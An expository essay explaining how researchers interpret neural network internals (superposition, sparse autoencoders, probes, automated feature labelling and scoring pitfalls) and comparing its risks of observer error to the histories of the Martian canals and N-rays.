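# What Martian canals, N-rays and similar observer errors teach about reading neural network internals

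## How researchers read the inside of a neural network, and how a reader can go wrong

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the program does its task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. Engineers can then inspect every arithmetic step without knowing why those steps produce the behaviour they see. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compares this problem to the one neuroscientists face in studying the brain. The field of interpretability tries to explain how the steps produce the behaviour. Its mechanistic branch studies the computations inside a network as well as its inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,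 2026) surveys this branch at length.

This work produces descriptions, such as "this part of the network detects Arabic script". A person or another program has to look at evidence and write them. Skilled observers have gone badly wrong at similar work. Astronomers mapped canals on Mars for decades, and physicists measured the properties of a radiation they called N-rays, but neither the canals nor the rays exist. Experiments can help show whether people who read networks make the same sort of mistake, but those experiments are hard to understand without some vocabulary.

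### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers that compute new numbers from the old ones. Each position in a list is called a unit, or neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. A layer with 512 neurons therefore produces 512 activations for every token.

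The obvious approach is to take one neuron at a time and look for what raises its activation. A neuron that is high on the word "blue" and near zero on everything else is easy to name, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). A neuron in a well-known image classifier responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons like these polysemantic.

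The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested the idea by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) offers an even smaller illustration, three colours in two dimensions. One way to manage that is to give each colour its own direction, meaning a fixed mixture of the two activations, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

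red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying the two activations by the two entries for red and adding the results measures how much red is present. When only red is present, the red reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which the network can discard by setting negative numbers to zero. When red and green are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning they are seldom present at the same time. It also leaves no neuron that responds to only one colour. The first neuron, for example, changes with all three.

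Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and a neuron can respond to several features without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron switches on for only one feature, the network's average prediction error (the negative log of the probability it gives the correct token) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it switches on for two, the error is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to two features. On either account, a reader cannot assume that each neuron has one meaning.

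### The instruments

A saliency map shows which parts of an input a prediction depends on. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "dog". For each pixel, software calculates how much the "dog" score would change if that pixel alone changed slightly, then brightens the pixels with the largest effect. The map locates influential pixels but, as Barez and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how the network represents them or what later layers do with them. If the ears and muzzle light up, most viewers will conclude that the network recognises dogs by their faces, which the map alone doesn't establish.

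A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To find out whether a language model registers the sentiment of film reviews, a researcher collects its activations on several hundred reviews already labelled positive or negative, fits the probe to some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this doesn't establish whether the model uses it. The paper cites a parallel from human vision. Experimenters can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

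The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to get round polysemantic neurons, and a good deal of the evidence for and against interpretability concerns it. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few entries of a large dictionary. Call the list of activations x. An encoder turns x into a much longer list z, in which most numbers are zero. A decoder then rebuilds x by adding up directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its number in z:

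x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant offset. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many entries at once, and λ sets the relative weight of the two. (Counting the active entries would be more natural, but small adjustments don't change the count, so it can't guide training.) Bricken and colleagues trained one SAE to rewrite the activations of a 512-neuron layer using 4,096 entries, including separate entries for DNA sequences, Hebrew and Arabic script. Dictionaries have since grown. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 73,728 entries for one layer of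 Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

Researchers read the entries as features, though the loss does not measure meaning, or even the output of the network under study. Training keeps whatever helps to rebuild activations using few entries at a time. People have found that they can name many of the entries, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

A circuit is a small part of a network that its discoverers say carries out one behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, considers it a promising candidate for a mechanism that recurs across models. Suppose a model splits the name "Schiaparelli" into the tokens "Schia" and "parelli", and "Schia" appears again later in the passage. The circuit uses two attention heads, components that copy information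 from one position in the text to another. One head has already recorded, at the position of "parelli", that the previous token was "Schia". At the second "Schia", the other head matches the current token to that record and raises the probability of "parelli". Researchers check a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well the circuit alone reproduces the whole network's behaviour.

Activation patching tests such proposals by experiment. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in the city of" while overwriting some activations with the stored ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the overwritten part carries something that affects the answer. Ablation, a cruder related method, sets the activations to zero or otherwise removes them. Either way, the researcher learns that a part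 affects the answer, but not what the part does. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers remove attention heads, later components partly compensate, so the measured change combines the head's role with the response of everything downstream.

### From activations to a label

An SAE yields tens of thousands of features that are numbered but not labelled. The labels come from a separate procedure, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated on a large scale in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave another language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens emphasised and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description. One feature was active on phrases such as "want to quickly circle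 back" and "were forced to retreat". The second model described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200, so labels are produced in such large numbers that nobody reads most of them before they are used.

Since a label can be wrong, the procedure also needs a score. The original method, simulation, measures how well a reader can predict the activations on other text from the label alone. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a description from five of a feature's twenty most active fragments. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activation at every token, on a scale from 0 to 10, in ten further fragments, five of them highly active and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and true values,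 which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute. In detection, the scoring model judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether the label describes them.

A feature's label depends on which passages it is based on. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the passages where a feature is most active tend to be crisp but fail on the rest of its range. Labels written from the whole range can be too vague to be useful. The problem is large even in a good case, such as the Arabic-script feature of Bricken and colleagues. Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens where that feature is strongly active but 25% where it is barely active, a difference that someone who looked only at the strongest activations would miss.

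Newer protocols guard against some of this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws examples from every quarter of the activation range, uses different articles for writing labels and for testing them, and has two language models test each other's labels. It also includes harder negatives, which are passages that activate a similar feature but not the one being labeled. People are also doing less of the work. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), AI agents propose competing labels, test them and rank them.

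Even a high score supports only a limited claim. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates two claims that a label might express: that the neuron is active on all and only the inputs described, and that the described concept influences the network's behaviour through that neuron. Simulation, detection and fuzzing provide evidence about the first claim. Testing the second requires an intervention, such as when Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic feature to zero and saw the model's predictions of Arabic characters get worse. They were concerned that, because an SAE learns from activations alone, its features could in principle reflect patterns in the training text that the network never uses.

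### Three different mistakes

According to *Mars Before the Space Age* (2008), observers of Mars straining at the limit of vision saw narrow lines where there were at best roughly aligned spots and streaks. Someone reading a list of passages can also see a pattern in ambiguous material. Suppose the five passages that most strongly activate a feature mention bread dough, a flooding river, share prices, a choir and a hot afternoon. "Things that rise" fits all five, but so might "change over time" or "sensory description", and a determined reader could probably find a theme in five passages drawn at random from a newspaper. The label feels like a discovery because it fits, but it hasn't been tested on passages where it could fail. Fresh passages can provide that test, as long as the person judging them does not know which ones activated the feature.

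An artefact is a pattern in the data that was produced by the method of observation. Careful readers can all see it correctly and still mistake it for a property of the object they are studying. SAEs produce a well-documented artefact called feature absorption. For example, a dictionary may contain a feature for words starting with S that is active on nearly all such words but inactive on "short". This happens because the dictionary has a separate feature for "short" that has taken over part of the S direction, and the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active than when two are. A reader who doesn't know this might wrongly infer that the network treats "short" as an exception.

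Scores can have artefacts too. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 91% of the passages where the feature was active, the software had cut the text so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was 0.979 accurate, where chance is 0.5. The language models that did read the labels reached 0.838. The stored runs do not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. There is little sign that the language models used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few items where it gave the wrong answer. Still, a high score is poor evidence that a label is good if a rule can achieve it without reading the label.

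Cherry-picking, or selecting the cases that fit, can mislead even when every reading is correct. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI automatically labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 labels, roughly one in three hundred, scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly. A paper that showed only twenty of the best could be accurate about all twenty and still give readers a false idea of GPT-2. OpenAI avoided that by publishing the total. Bricken and colleagues likewise say that the features they examine most closely were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Without such a statement, readers can't detect the problem by studying the examples, because they don't know how many others there were.

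### Why older sciences come into it

Interpretability researchers themselves compare their field to other sciences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish, compares the field's problems to those of neuroscience and of psychology during its replication crisis. Hu and colleagues see the same path in research on brains and artificial networks. Researchers first found single neurons that seemed to represent things such as faces, then came to doubt what a selective neuron explains.

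Researchers who interpret neural networks work in a situation similar to that of the observers who reported Martian canals and N-rays. Someone must interpret a bright patch on a saliency map or a column of text fragments before it becomes a finding. Training makes researchers quicker to spot a familiar pattern, and may also make them quicker to see one that isn't there. They also often have a hypothesis in mind. A researcher who is looking for signs of deception in a model and finds a feature active on passages about lying already has an attractive label for it before checking whether the feature is equally active on passages about fiction or poker. Hu and colleagues describe how researchers tend to assume, more generally, that a phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method happened to return promising results.

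Researchers have far more access to a neural network than an astronomer at a telescope has to a planet. Anthropic points out that they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. But for most features of a large model, they have no independent record of the right answer to check a label against, whereas astronomers eventually had close-up spacecraft photographs of Mars.

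## The canals of Mars, 1877 to 1965

Astronomers began mapping a network of fine lines on Mars in 1877, and no spacecraft photographed the planet up close until 1965. In between, some very good observers drew the lines, named them and largely agreed on where they ran, while others with equally good eyes and sometimes better telescopes never saw one.

### A small disc in moving air

Mars is about twice as wide as the Moon, but Becker notes in *The Martian Canals Controversy* that even at its closest it is more than 140 times as far away. It therefore looks about a seventieth as wide as the full Moon. Magnification helps only so far, because the Earth's moving air makes the image shimmer. On an ordinary night an observer could see the polar caps, the large dark areas and little else. Finer detail appeared in brief moments when the air was steady, so observers waited at the eyepiece, sometimes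 for hours, and drew what they remembered. Good opportunities were also rare. Earth overtakes Mars, an event called an opposition, about every two years and two months, and only about one opposition in seven brings the planets really close.

The telescope set a limit of its own. Two points blur into one when the angle between them, in radians, is smaller than about

θ = 1.22 λ / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the diameter of the lens. For green light and a 22-centimetre lens, this comes to about 170 kilometres on Mars at its closest. For an 83-centimetre lens it is about 45 kilometres. An observer can still detect a dark line narrower than the limit, because it dims the light around it, but can't tell it from a row of closely spaced spots.

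*The Question of Life on Mars*, a 1908 review article in the *Edinburgh Review*, quotes at length a description of seeing a canal by Percival Lowell, the canals' most famous defender. In his account, a thread appears across the planet's disc and vanishes before the observer can place it. It comes back, and after three or four glimpses the observer is convinced. After that, canals appear more often and in more detail to someone "backed by the knowledge of what he is to see". Lowell was advising beginners, but he was also describing how expectation could become part of the method.

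### Schiaparelli's map

Giovanni Schiaparelli, who directed the Brera Observatory in Milan, was an exceptionally careful observer. Sheehan's *The Planet Mars* reports that he made 11,000 measurements of double stars, some of them remarkably close pairs for a telescope with only a 22-centimetre lens. He used the same telescope to map Mars at its close opposition in September 1877. His map showed thin dark lines between the dark areas, which most astronomers then took for seas. He called the lines *canali*, an Italian word for either channels or canals. English writers chose "canals", which suggests that somebody dug them, although Schiaparelli thought they were natural.

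According to Sheehan, however, Henry Pratt, an Englishman with a telescope of about the same size, found that year that the markings looked stippled when the view was clearest. Pratt reported that what had first seemed a broad hazy streak often broke up into separate masses of shading, and that a pencil drawing could not reproduce the effect. Schiaparelli's map, by contrast, looked precise. *Seeing and Interpreting Martian Oceans and Canals*, from the Library of Congress, attributes part of the map's authority to this apparent precision, which other astronomers couldn't match.

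At the next opposition, in 1879, Schiaparelli drew the lines straighter and narrower. He also came to report that some of them had doubled, with two parallel canals where he had earlier seen one. For several years almost nobody else could see any of this. In a chapter reproduced by the online library Bibliomania, Lowell presented Schiaparelli as unfortunate to be ahead of his time, which implies that the other observers had yet to catch up.

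In 1886 several astronomers also reported canals, including Henri Perrotin and Louis Thollon, who observed at Nice with one of the largest telescopes of the day. Schiaparelli's maps had been circulating for years, so these observers knew what a canal should look like and where to find it. Their reports showed that other people could see what Schiaparelli saw, but that would have happened whether the lines were real or the observers merely expected to see them. A better test would have used skilled observers who had never seen the maps.

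### Lowell goes to Arizona

Lowell was a wealthy Bostonian who had studied mathematics at Harvard and written several books about East Asia. At Christmas 1893 an aunt gave him a survey of what astronomers had seen on Mars, and by May 1894 he had an observatory at Flagstaff, Arizona. On 22 May, before he had observed Mars from there, he told the Boston Scientific Society that the most self-evident explanation of the canals, that intelligent beings had made them, was probably the true one.

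He was less confident in his early notes, which Sheehan quotes. On 7 June he recorded a canal. Two days later he glimpsed it as a double line and wrote that such glimpses "may or may not be the truth". On 19 June he could see no canals at all, "with the best will in the world". After a break in Boston he returned in August and was soon sketching them in great numbers, much as Schiaparelli had.

In the preface to *Mars*, Lowell counted 917 drawings and sketches from the season that ended in April 1895. Three people made the observations, all at one site and already familiar with Schiaparelli's work. Repetition averages out random drawing mistakes but doesn't correct an error that all the drawings share.

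Lowell theorized from these drawings that Mars was drying out and that its inhabitants had dug canals to bring water from the melting polar caps to oases in the desert. He reported that the canals darkened in sequence from the pole towards the equator each spring, some weeks after the melt, which was about the delay expected if vegetation were sprouting along them.

### Lowell's best arguments

Lowell argued that a large telescope under turbulent air shows less than a smaller one under steady air, and he had chosen a high, dry site for that reason. The argument was sound, but he also wrote in *Mars* that "Negative evidence is no evidence at all", and his side routinely blamed a failure to see canals on the site or the observer. Edward Emerson Barnard, perhaps the most respected observer of the period, had never seen anything like a canal, though he had worked at the Lick Observatory in California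 under conditions that the *Edinburgh Review* writer considered comparable to Lowell's. The reviewer called this one of the most curious facts in the planet's history but set it aside on the grounds that one negative result couldn't outweigh many positive ones. If failures to see canals didn't count, it is hard to say what observation from Earth could have counted against them.

Lowell's best evidence was that different people compiled maps from the Flagstaff drawings and arrived at substantially the same network, which extended Schiaparelli's and hardly contradicted it. The reviewer found it almost impossible to believe that such work was wrong. But the staff did not all draw the same markings. Sheehan (2019) reports in *Treading Carefully* that two of Lowell's long-serving assistants, Vesto Slipher and Carl Lampland, drew only a few diffuse bands and streaks, while Vesto's younger brother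 Earl drew canals almost indistinguishable from Lowell's. Andrew Douglass drew plenty of canals until his experiments with artificial planets convinced him that such markings could be illusions, after which he drew none. Lowell dismissed him in 1901, after reading a letter in which Douglass accused him of hunting for facts to support a speculation.

So agreement between observers depended partly on what they believed. Sheehan compares copying an admired predecessor to solving a mathematics problem with the answer in the back of the book. Interpretability researchers who have read the same papers may agree on a feature's label for similar reasons.

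Mercury is a cleaner example, because astronomers later measured its rotation by radar. Schiaparelli concluded in 1889 that Mercury turns once in 88 days, the length of its year, so that one side always faces the Sun. Lowell and several others reported the same period, and later observers drew closely matching maps. The real period is about 58.65 days. That is close to half the time Mercury takes to return to the same position as seen from Earth, so northern observers, who looked when the planet was best placed, tended to see the same features each time. This unrepresentative sampling caused the initial error, and expectation sustained it. As Sheehan explains, the pattern drifts after about seven years, but by then Schiaparelli had made up his mind and stopped watching regularly.

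Lowell also rejected the theory that the canals were an optical illusion. In the preface to *Mars and Its Canals* (1906), he said he had tested every rival theory, from double vision to optical interference, and found each incompatible with the observations. When Evans and Maunder reported in 1903 that schoolboys copying a canal-free picture of Mars had drawn canals, he pointed to a repeat of the experiment in France in which no boy drew a false line. He accepted that the eye can join faint shadings into lines, but only at the limit of vision, and insisted that clearly seen canals were well within that limit.

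The French result showed that the illusion doesn't always occur, which supporters of the illusion theory could accept. It was also negative evidence, which Lowell refused to accept about canals. His claim about the limit of vision is more serious, since it would have defeated the theory if true. But he had no measurement of the canals apart from the view through the eyepiece. He judged that they were well within the limit because they looked distinct, and an illusion can look distinct too.

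The last argument was about probability. If a theory explains one set of details with odds of three to one in its favour, Lowell reasoned, and an unrelated set with odds of four to one, the combined odds are twelve to one. Two further sets at five to one each bring them to

3 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 300 to 1.

The multiplication is valid if we start from even odds and the sets of details are independent. Lowell's were not independent, because the straightness of the canals, their meeting at the oases and their seasonal darkening all came from the same drawings by the same few people. If those people were joining faint details into lines, that one error would account for much of the evidence.

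The strangest thing about the network was how many junctions lay on the same straight line. The reviewer asked readers to imagine Paris, Cologne, Berlin, Warsaw and Moscow on one perfectly straight canal, with other straight canals linking each of them to further cities. No engineer would or could build that, so he concluded that the canals were not irrigation works but a fascinating natural formation for astronomers to explain. He doesn't seem to have considered that an arrangement which made no sense as engineering or geology might be a reason to doubt the drawings.

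### Spokes on Venus

Lowell's observations of Venus are the best test of his belief that a distinct line must be real. He began them in August 1896 with a new 24-inch telescope. At first he described the markings in his log as "too elusive to map". By early October he was seeing dark spokes radiating from a hub, and he published a map that named them. He called them surprisingly distinct and said that only very bad air could hide them. Since they were always visible, he concluded that Venus had no clouds. A year earlier, in his book *Mars*, he had correctly written that clouds hide almost all of Venus's surface.

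Hardly anyone outside Flagstaff saw the spokes on Venus. Barnard went there in 1898 to look for them. Most of the nights were poor, but on one the image was quite steady, and he saw no markings while a staff member beside him saw the usual ones. Lowell's secretary, Wrexie Leonard, was the only other person drawing Venus at Flagstaff in 1896 who made the spokes nearly as bold as Lowell did.

The likely cause is how Lowell used his telescope. Because Venus is dazzling and his lens produced false colour, he covered all but the central 1.6 to 3 inches of the lens. At a magnification of 140, this left a beam only 0.29 to 0.54 millimetres wide entering his eye. A beam this narrow casts sharp shadows of structures inside the eye. In 1897 Douglass described a similar effect, circles and radial lines like a spider's web, and attributed it to flaws in the eye's lens. Sheehan and Thomas Dobbins later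 proposed that Lowell's telescope had worked as an ophthalmoscope, the instrument doctors use to look into the eye, and that he was mapping the shadows of his own retinal blood vessels.

Nobody can now test whether Lowell was seeing the blood vessels in his own eye when he drew Venus, but that would explain why the pattern was so stable and why Barnard couldn't see it. It explains Leonard's drawings less well, since she would have seen her own blood vessels and not Lowell's, and Sheehan suspects that suggestion played a part there. It also doesn't apply easily to Mars, because Lowell usually left 12 to 16 inches of the lens uncovered when he observed it. If the explanation is right, Lowell saw a real and repeatable pattern, and his only mistake was to place it on Venus.

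Lowell doubted the spokes enough to publish a retraction in 1902, which C-Lab's *Exploding the Myth of “Flagstaff Seeing”* describes as unique in his career. When he looked at Venus the next year, he saw the spokes again and declared them beyond the possibility of illusion. He had taken precautions, such as trying to hold his eye still, and he had concluded from experiments with wires that a hallucinated line lacks a certain "sense of reality". But these precautions all relied on the same eye and judgement as the observations. He was still observing Venus in 1914, and his views had not changed.

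### The photographs

Photography seemed to offer a record of Mars that did not depend on anyone's drawing. Lampland built a camera for the Flagstaff telescope, and in 1905 he apparently photographed some of the canals. Because moving air blurs the image during an exposure, he took many pictures in quick succession, hoping the air would be steady for a few of them. He also used a filter matched to the colours that the lens focused best. The Royal Photographic Society gave him a medal.

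Most people could not find the canals in the photographs. Lowell said that the finest detail was visible only on the original negatives, and at first only paper prints crossed the Atlantic. W. H. Wesley, an expert trusted by the *Edinburgh Review* writer, could make out three or four of the main canals on the prints, and others saw fewer. Even those were uncertain, because Schiaparelli pointed out in his final letter to Lowell that the plates Earl Slipher used had linear defects that tended to produce canal-like marks in the prints (McKim 2009, *E.-M. Antoniadi, 1870–1944*).

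A photograph without canals did not refute them either. Lowell had correctly predicted that the camera would record only coarser details, because the eye can use a brief moment of clear viewing and a photographic plate cannot. Photography still hurt his case, because many people could now examine the same image and disagree about it. The Library of Congress suggests that this made the crisp older maps look subjective.

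### Meudon, September 1909

Eugène Antoniadi directed the Mars section of the British Astronomical Association, and his map of Mars from the 1896 opposition is covered in canals. As late as 1903, according to daviddarling.info, he upheld their "incontestable reality". In 1909 the Meudon Observatory near Paris invited him to use its 83-centimetre refractor, the largest in Europe.

His first night there was 20 September, four days before opposition. The air was exceptionally still, and he never had such good conditions again. At a magnification of 320, he saw a mass of irregular detail that held steady, including a dark region spotted like a leopard skin (Sheehan, 2023, *E. M. Antoniadi*). There was far too much to copy at the eyepiece, so he memorised one small area at a time, then drew the whole at a table.

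In a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, Antoniadi wrote that anyone who spends hours observing Mars with a medium-sized telescope is liable to glimpse straight lines, usually for about a quarter of a second. A large telescope shows a winding, knotted band in the same place, or the ragged edge of a shaded area. Pratt had reported something close to this in 1877. Antoniadi did not accuse earlier observers of making things up. His account explained why people saw canals and why they tended to see them in the same places.

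Lowell had advised Antoniadi to cover part of the lens, as he regularly did himself, because a wide beam passes through more of the moving air. When Antoniadi's drawings reached Lowell in November, Lowell replied that slight blurring had broken continuous lines into patches. The drawings alone couldn't settle whether the lines were continuous, because one man had made them from memory and each side could say that the other's telescope had distorted the view.

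Some of the deciding evidence came from Flagstaff, where Earl Slipher photographed Mars in 1909. McKim reports that Slipher's pictures agreed perfectly with Antoniadi's drawings and not at all with Lowell's. That autumn Lowell announced two new canals but missed the most obvious real change in that part of the planet, the great enlargement of a dark spot called Lacus Moeris. He also mistook the effects of a planet-wide dust storm for bad air on Earth. Barnard was photographing Mars too, at the Yerkes Observatory, and Drew Ex Machina's *The Best Images of Mars 1909* (2020) describes his pictures as valuable because they are free of artistic interpretation. *2009 Paris/Meudon* (2009) records that photographic plates taken at the Pic du Midi in the French Pyrenees showed no canals. These photographs could show whose drawings got the larger markings right, but they could not rule out extremely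 fine lines.

Antoniadi was a skilled observer, but he also made mistakes. He thought the green tints he saw in 1909 might be forests, and in the 1920s he wrongly confirmed Schiaparelli's rotation period for Mercury. The case against the canals was still strong, because a better instrument had shown detail in place of the lines and independent photographs supported that detail.

### Why the canals lasted until 1965

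Most English, French and Italian astronomers accepted Antoniadi's account fairly soon, as did leading Americans such as Barnard, but Lowell did not. He owned his observatory, published its bulletins and could reach the public directly. In November 1909, two months after the night at Meudon, Alexander Graham Bell wrote to his wife that there was no escape from the conclusion that intelligent beings lived on Mars. Lowell was still filling lecture halls in 1916, the year he died. His senior staff stayed loyal, and in 1927 the observatory's new trustee asked them to bring his Mars theories up to date. Earl Slipher finally published a book on the planet in 1962.

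Astronomers also had better reasons to hesitate. Few could repeat Antoniadi's observations, which required a very large telescope and a nearly perfect night, and dome repairs closed the Meudon telescope for years. McKim thinks that freshly settled dust had also made the surface look unusually patchy in 1909. The dispute had narrowed too, because some canal names were now accepted for real, if irregular, dark bands. An astronomer could therefore reject Lowell's Martian engineers and still believe in roughly linear markings. According to a 1965 reference book on the space sciences, most astronomers probably believed in such markings.

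Mariner 4 flew past Mars in July 1965. Its pictures showed craters and barren ground, and its measurements put the air pressure at less than a hundredth of Earth's. The pictures covered only about one per cent of the surface and showed no canals there. They could not rule out canals elsewhere, but water could not have flowed through open channels in air so thin. Spacecraft have since mapped the whole planet. Of the hundreds of canals that observers drew and named, perhaps one, Coprates, matches a large linear feature, the canyon system now called Valles Marineris.

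## N-rays, 1903 to 1906

René Blondlot announced N-rays in March 1903, and by 1905 most physicists had decided that they did not exist. N-rays were easier to test than the Martian canals. Nobody could change anything on Mars to see whether the canals changed too, but a visitor to Blondlot's laboratory could block the rays, or remove the part of the apparatus that supposedly bent them, and then ask him what he saw.

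### A respected physicist and a faint spark

René Blondlot was a professor of physics at Nancy, in eastern France. *Os "raios N" de René Blondlot*, Martins's history of the affair, describes him as a careful experimenter who was gifted at timing very fast events. He measured the speed of radio waves in air, which their discoverer, Heinrich Hertz, had not done, and his best value was within 1% of the speed of light. The Academy of Sciences in Paris gave him prizes in 1893 and 1899.

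He also had good reason to think that more kinds of radiation remained to be found. Hertz had produced radio waves in 1888, Wilhelm Röntgen had come across X-rays in 1895, and Henri Becquerel had found radioactivity in 1896. Nobody had predicted X-rays, and scientists published more than a thousand papers on them in 1896 alone. Martins also mentions false reports of invisible rays from chalk and candle flames, nearly all of which physicists soon forgot.

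Early in 1903 Blondlot was testing whether X-rays are polarised, meaning they vibrate more in one direction than in others. His detector was a tiny electric spark between two wire points. X-rays seemed to brighten the spark, so he turned the gap to different angles and watched for changes in brightness. In *"N" Rays*, his collected papers in English, Blondlot (1905) called the effect easy to observe as long as the spark was "very small and faint".

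The spark seemed brighter in one position than in another. Quartz, sugar and mica appeared to rotate the direction in which it was brightest, as they do with polarised light. Blondlot's observations with mica implied that it bent the rays, so he tried a prism. He put the spark to one side of the beam, where the rays could not reach it, and placed a quartz prism in their path. The spark brightened. It did not brighten when he turned the prism round or replaced it with a flat plate. Other physicists had tried to bend X-rays with prisms and failed, so Blondlot concluded that he had found "a new species of light", which he later named after Nancy.

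Martins argues that this paper would count as a model of scientific method if the rays had been real. Judging brightness by eye was normal, and both Röntgen and Becquerel had done it. The reversed prism and the flat plate were sensible controls. But Blondlot judged each result by eye, knowing how he had set the prism and what effect to expect. He also wrote that the spark brightened if the prism was "properly set", so an observer who saw no change could keep adjusting the prism until he saw the spark brighten. An interpretability researcher has similar freedom when trying one layer after another until a clean feature appears.

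Blondlot's measurements were very consistent. Using a gas lamp and a quartz lens, he reported locating the focus of the rays to within 3 or 4 millimetres. From its position he calculated the refractive index, which measures how strongly quartz bends the rays. One lens gave 2.93, and another with nearly three times the focal length gave 2.942. He also reported three other kinds of ray, with indices of 2.62, 2.436 and 2.29. The physicist Georges Sagnac then showed that the same bright spots fitted the equations for a single kind of ray, with a wavelength of about 0.2 millimetres, spreading out as it passed through the lens. The data were therefore regular enough to support two rival theories, although there were no rays. Expectation could have produced some of this regularity, because anyone who knew the index from one lens could calculate where another should focus the rays.

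### Who saw the rays and who did not

Blondlot soon added other detectors, including a small gas flame and screens coated with faintly glowing calcium sulphide. He also reported new sources, such as the Sun, hot metal and hardened steel. Augustin Charpentier, professor of medical physics at Nancy, reported rays from nerves and tensed muscles, and believed he could trace the outline of a living heart. He also thought the rays sharpened eyesight. *René Blondlot et les rayons N* (Bloch, 1986) describes a common demonstration of this in Blondlot's laboratory. The experimenter stood in a dark room a few metres from a clock and held a cane at eye level. When he bent the cane hard, the clock face seemed to light up and then slowly fade.

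Researchers published many papers on N-rays, which did not exist. The index of the Academy's journal lists nine for the second half of 1903 and 53 for the first half of 1904. Bloch puts the total at nearly 300 articles in three years by about a hundred researchers besides Blondlot. The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907), which drew on a history of the affair by the French psychologist Henri Piéron, gives 176 original papers. Those who reported confirming the rays included Jean Becquerel, the son of Henri Becquerel.

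Many equally skilled people saw nothing, including Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer in Germany and Lord Kelvin and William Crookes in Britain. According to Bloch, most of the physicists who had at first welcomed the discovery then tried and failed to repeat it. The Nancy newspaper's science correspondent, an assistant in Blondlot's own laboratory, soon stopped believing in the rays. By June 1904 the doubts had reached the *New Zealand Times*, where *A New Discovery of Science* (1904) reported that people had received N-rays with "a certain amount of scepticism".

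Blondlot responded in 1904 by advising observers never to stare at the light but to see it, so to speak, without looking at it. The advice had some basis, since the eye detects faint light better slightly away from the centre of vision. But this also means that a small eye movement can make a faint spot look brighter or dimmer without any rays. The advice also let believers explain every failure by saying that the observer had looked in the wrong way. APS's *September 1904* records their further argument that people who saw nothing did not have sensitive enough eyes.

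### Wood's tests

Robert Wood, an American specialist in optics, had tried and failed to detect the rays in his own laboratory. According to The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell*, several physicists who had also failed discussed the problem at the British Association's annual congress in 1904 and agreed to send someone to Blondlot's laboratory. Wood went, and *Nature* published his letter about the visit, *The n-Rays*, on 29 September (Wood, 1904). He admitted that he had arrived "in a doubting frame of mind". He did not name Blondlot or Nancy, but physicists knew whose laboratory he meant.

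Wood's hosts began with the spark. An aluminium lens concentrated the rays on the spark, and a sheet of ground glass in front of it spread out the light. They told Wood that the glass would darken when someone put a hand in the path of the rays. He could see no change, and they blamed his eyes. So he offered to move his hand in and out of the path while they watched the glass and called out each time he did, and they were wrong every time. They reported the glass as alternately bright and dark while he held his hand still in the path, and when he moved it, the changes they reported did not match his movements.

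This test answered the complaint about Wood's eyes because it relied on the N-ray observers' eyes instead. Wood only had to know where his own hand was. The test would have been even better if he had counted the observers' answers and published the numbers, since readers had only a skeptic's word that the answers were unreliable.

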